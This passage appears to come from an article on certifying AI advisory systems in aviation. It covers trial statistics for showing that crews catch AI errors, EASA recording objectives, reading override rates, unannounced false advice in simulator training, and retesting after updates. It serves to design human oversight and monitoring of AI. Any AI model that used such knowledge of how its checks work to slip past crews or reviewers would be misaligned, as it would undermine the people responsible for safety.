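Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a miss, and a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If there are no misses, three divided by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on the rate.

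A good design will sometimes fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 0.1%, it has about a 26% chance of at least one miss in 299 trials. The manufacturer could plan in advance to allow one miss, but would need 473 trials to support the same 1% claim. Adding trials after seeing a miss, until the total looks acceptable, would make the stated confidence too high.

The trials also have to be independent. Giving ten crews six failures each produces 60 results, but results from the same crew are related, because careful crews will tend to catch more of the failures than careless ones. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between results from the same crew, the 60 trials carry about as much information as 24 independent ones, and a perfect score is still consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 12%. Crews also know what the experiment is about after the first bad recommendation, so each crew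 can be used for little more than one trial of an unannounced failure.

These numbers limit how much credit a person can be given for catching failures. Take the earlier function that fails once in a million hours and causes a crash if the crew miss it. After 299 clean trials, the evidence supports a crash rate no higher than about one in 100 million hours, which is still ten times too high. The manufacturer would have to make the failure rarer or add an independent safeguard, rather than run more trials. For an assistant whose errors are less dangerous, testing 60 crews could be enough.

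The result also applies only to the failure tested. Someone who catches a closed runway may still miss an outdated weather report, so manufacturers should test the failures that are most plausible and leave the least time to respond. Regulators should help choose them and keep some scenarios secret until the test.

### Recording what happens in service

No simulator test includes everything that crews will meet, so evidence still has to be collected after approval. Two objectives in EASA's concept paper cover part of this. Under EXP-08, the system's records should include the results of its checks on inputs, outputs and confidence. Under EXP-09, the applicant should provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after the event, how the system behaved and how the end user interacted with it.

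Air France 447 shows why records need to capture the interaction between the user and the system. The copilot flying the aircraft sat on the right, but the flight recorder did not store the airspeed shown on the right-hand display. Investigators knew what the aircraft did but could not be sure what speed he saw. For an AI-based assistant, a useful record would include the recommendation as it appeared on the screen, the alternatives shown beside it, any alerts, the user's response and its timing, and the model version.

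Pilots have reason to be wary of this much recording. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that data from pilots must not be used to punish them or for commercial purposes, and wants it used only with their collective consent. Protecting pilots from punishment also helps keep them willing to override the system. The demand for a share of the data's commercial value is for pilots and companies to negotiate, and investigators should not have to wait for the outcome.

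### Reading the override rate

Halldale reports that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them. One obvious indicator is how often people reject the system's advice, but it is easy to misread. If rejections fall from 5% to 2%, the system may have improved or its users may have stopped checking, and the log would look the same in both cases.

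To tell the difference, reviewers have to examine advice that people accepted. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations. Users reject 50, and reviewers later agree with 30 of the rejections. The reviewers also check a random 190 of the 950 accepted recommendations and find four that were wrong, which suggests about 20 wrong ones among all 950. The users therefore caught about 30 of 50 errors, or 60%. This estimate is more informative about oversight than the rejection rate, but it is rough. With only four errors in the sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 85%, so the reviewers would need a larger sample for firm conclusions.

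Reviewers should judge each recommendation and alert by what the user could have known at the time. A count of alerts and responses shows how busy people are, while a sample of quiet periods can reveal hazards that triggered no alert.

Airport security uses a more direct method, in which software inserts false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. This keeps screeners practised and measures how many they catch. Nobody should insert false advice into a real flight, because acting on it could cause an accident, but instructors can insert it without warning in recurrent simulator training. This would give crews practice with failures and the manufacturer a steady supply of new trials. An airline with 300 crews could collect one trial from each within one training cycle.

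### Testing again after an update

Service data can show that a model's performance is slipping because operating conditions have changed, such as new runway lighting for a landing system or new routes for a traffic model. EASA does not intend to let certified systems learn from this data by themselves. The agency told Halldale that developers must train a new version offline and introduce it through a controlled, documented change.

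An update can weaken oversight even when it improves the model. Say the old version makes 30 errors in 1,000 recommendations, nearly all for mountain airports. Users have learned to be careful there and catch 80% of the errors, so six reach the flight. The new version makes 15 errors in 1,000, five for mountain airports and ten scattered among airports where users have come to trust the model. If users catch 80% of the familiar errors and 30% of the new ones, eight reach the flight, two more than before.

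Developers can look for this problem before release by running both versions on the same recorded cases and examining every case where their answers differ. If the new version makes new kinds of error, users need to know about them, and a sample of crews should face those errors in an unannounced test. A small correction that doesn't change the pattern of errors may not need new trials with people.

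A full retest is most needed when an update changes the person's job. If a new version starts loading the route automatically, shortens the time for a veto or removes an alert that crews relied on, the earlier trials tested a different task. The manufacturer should not apply the miss rate from those trials to the new version, even if the trained model is unchanged.
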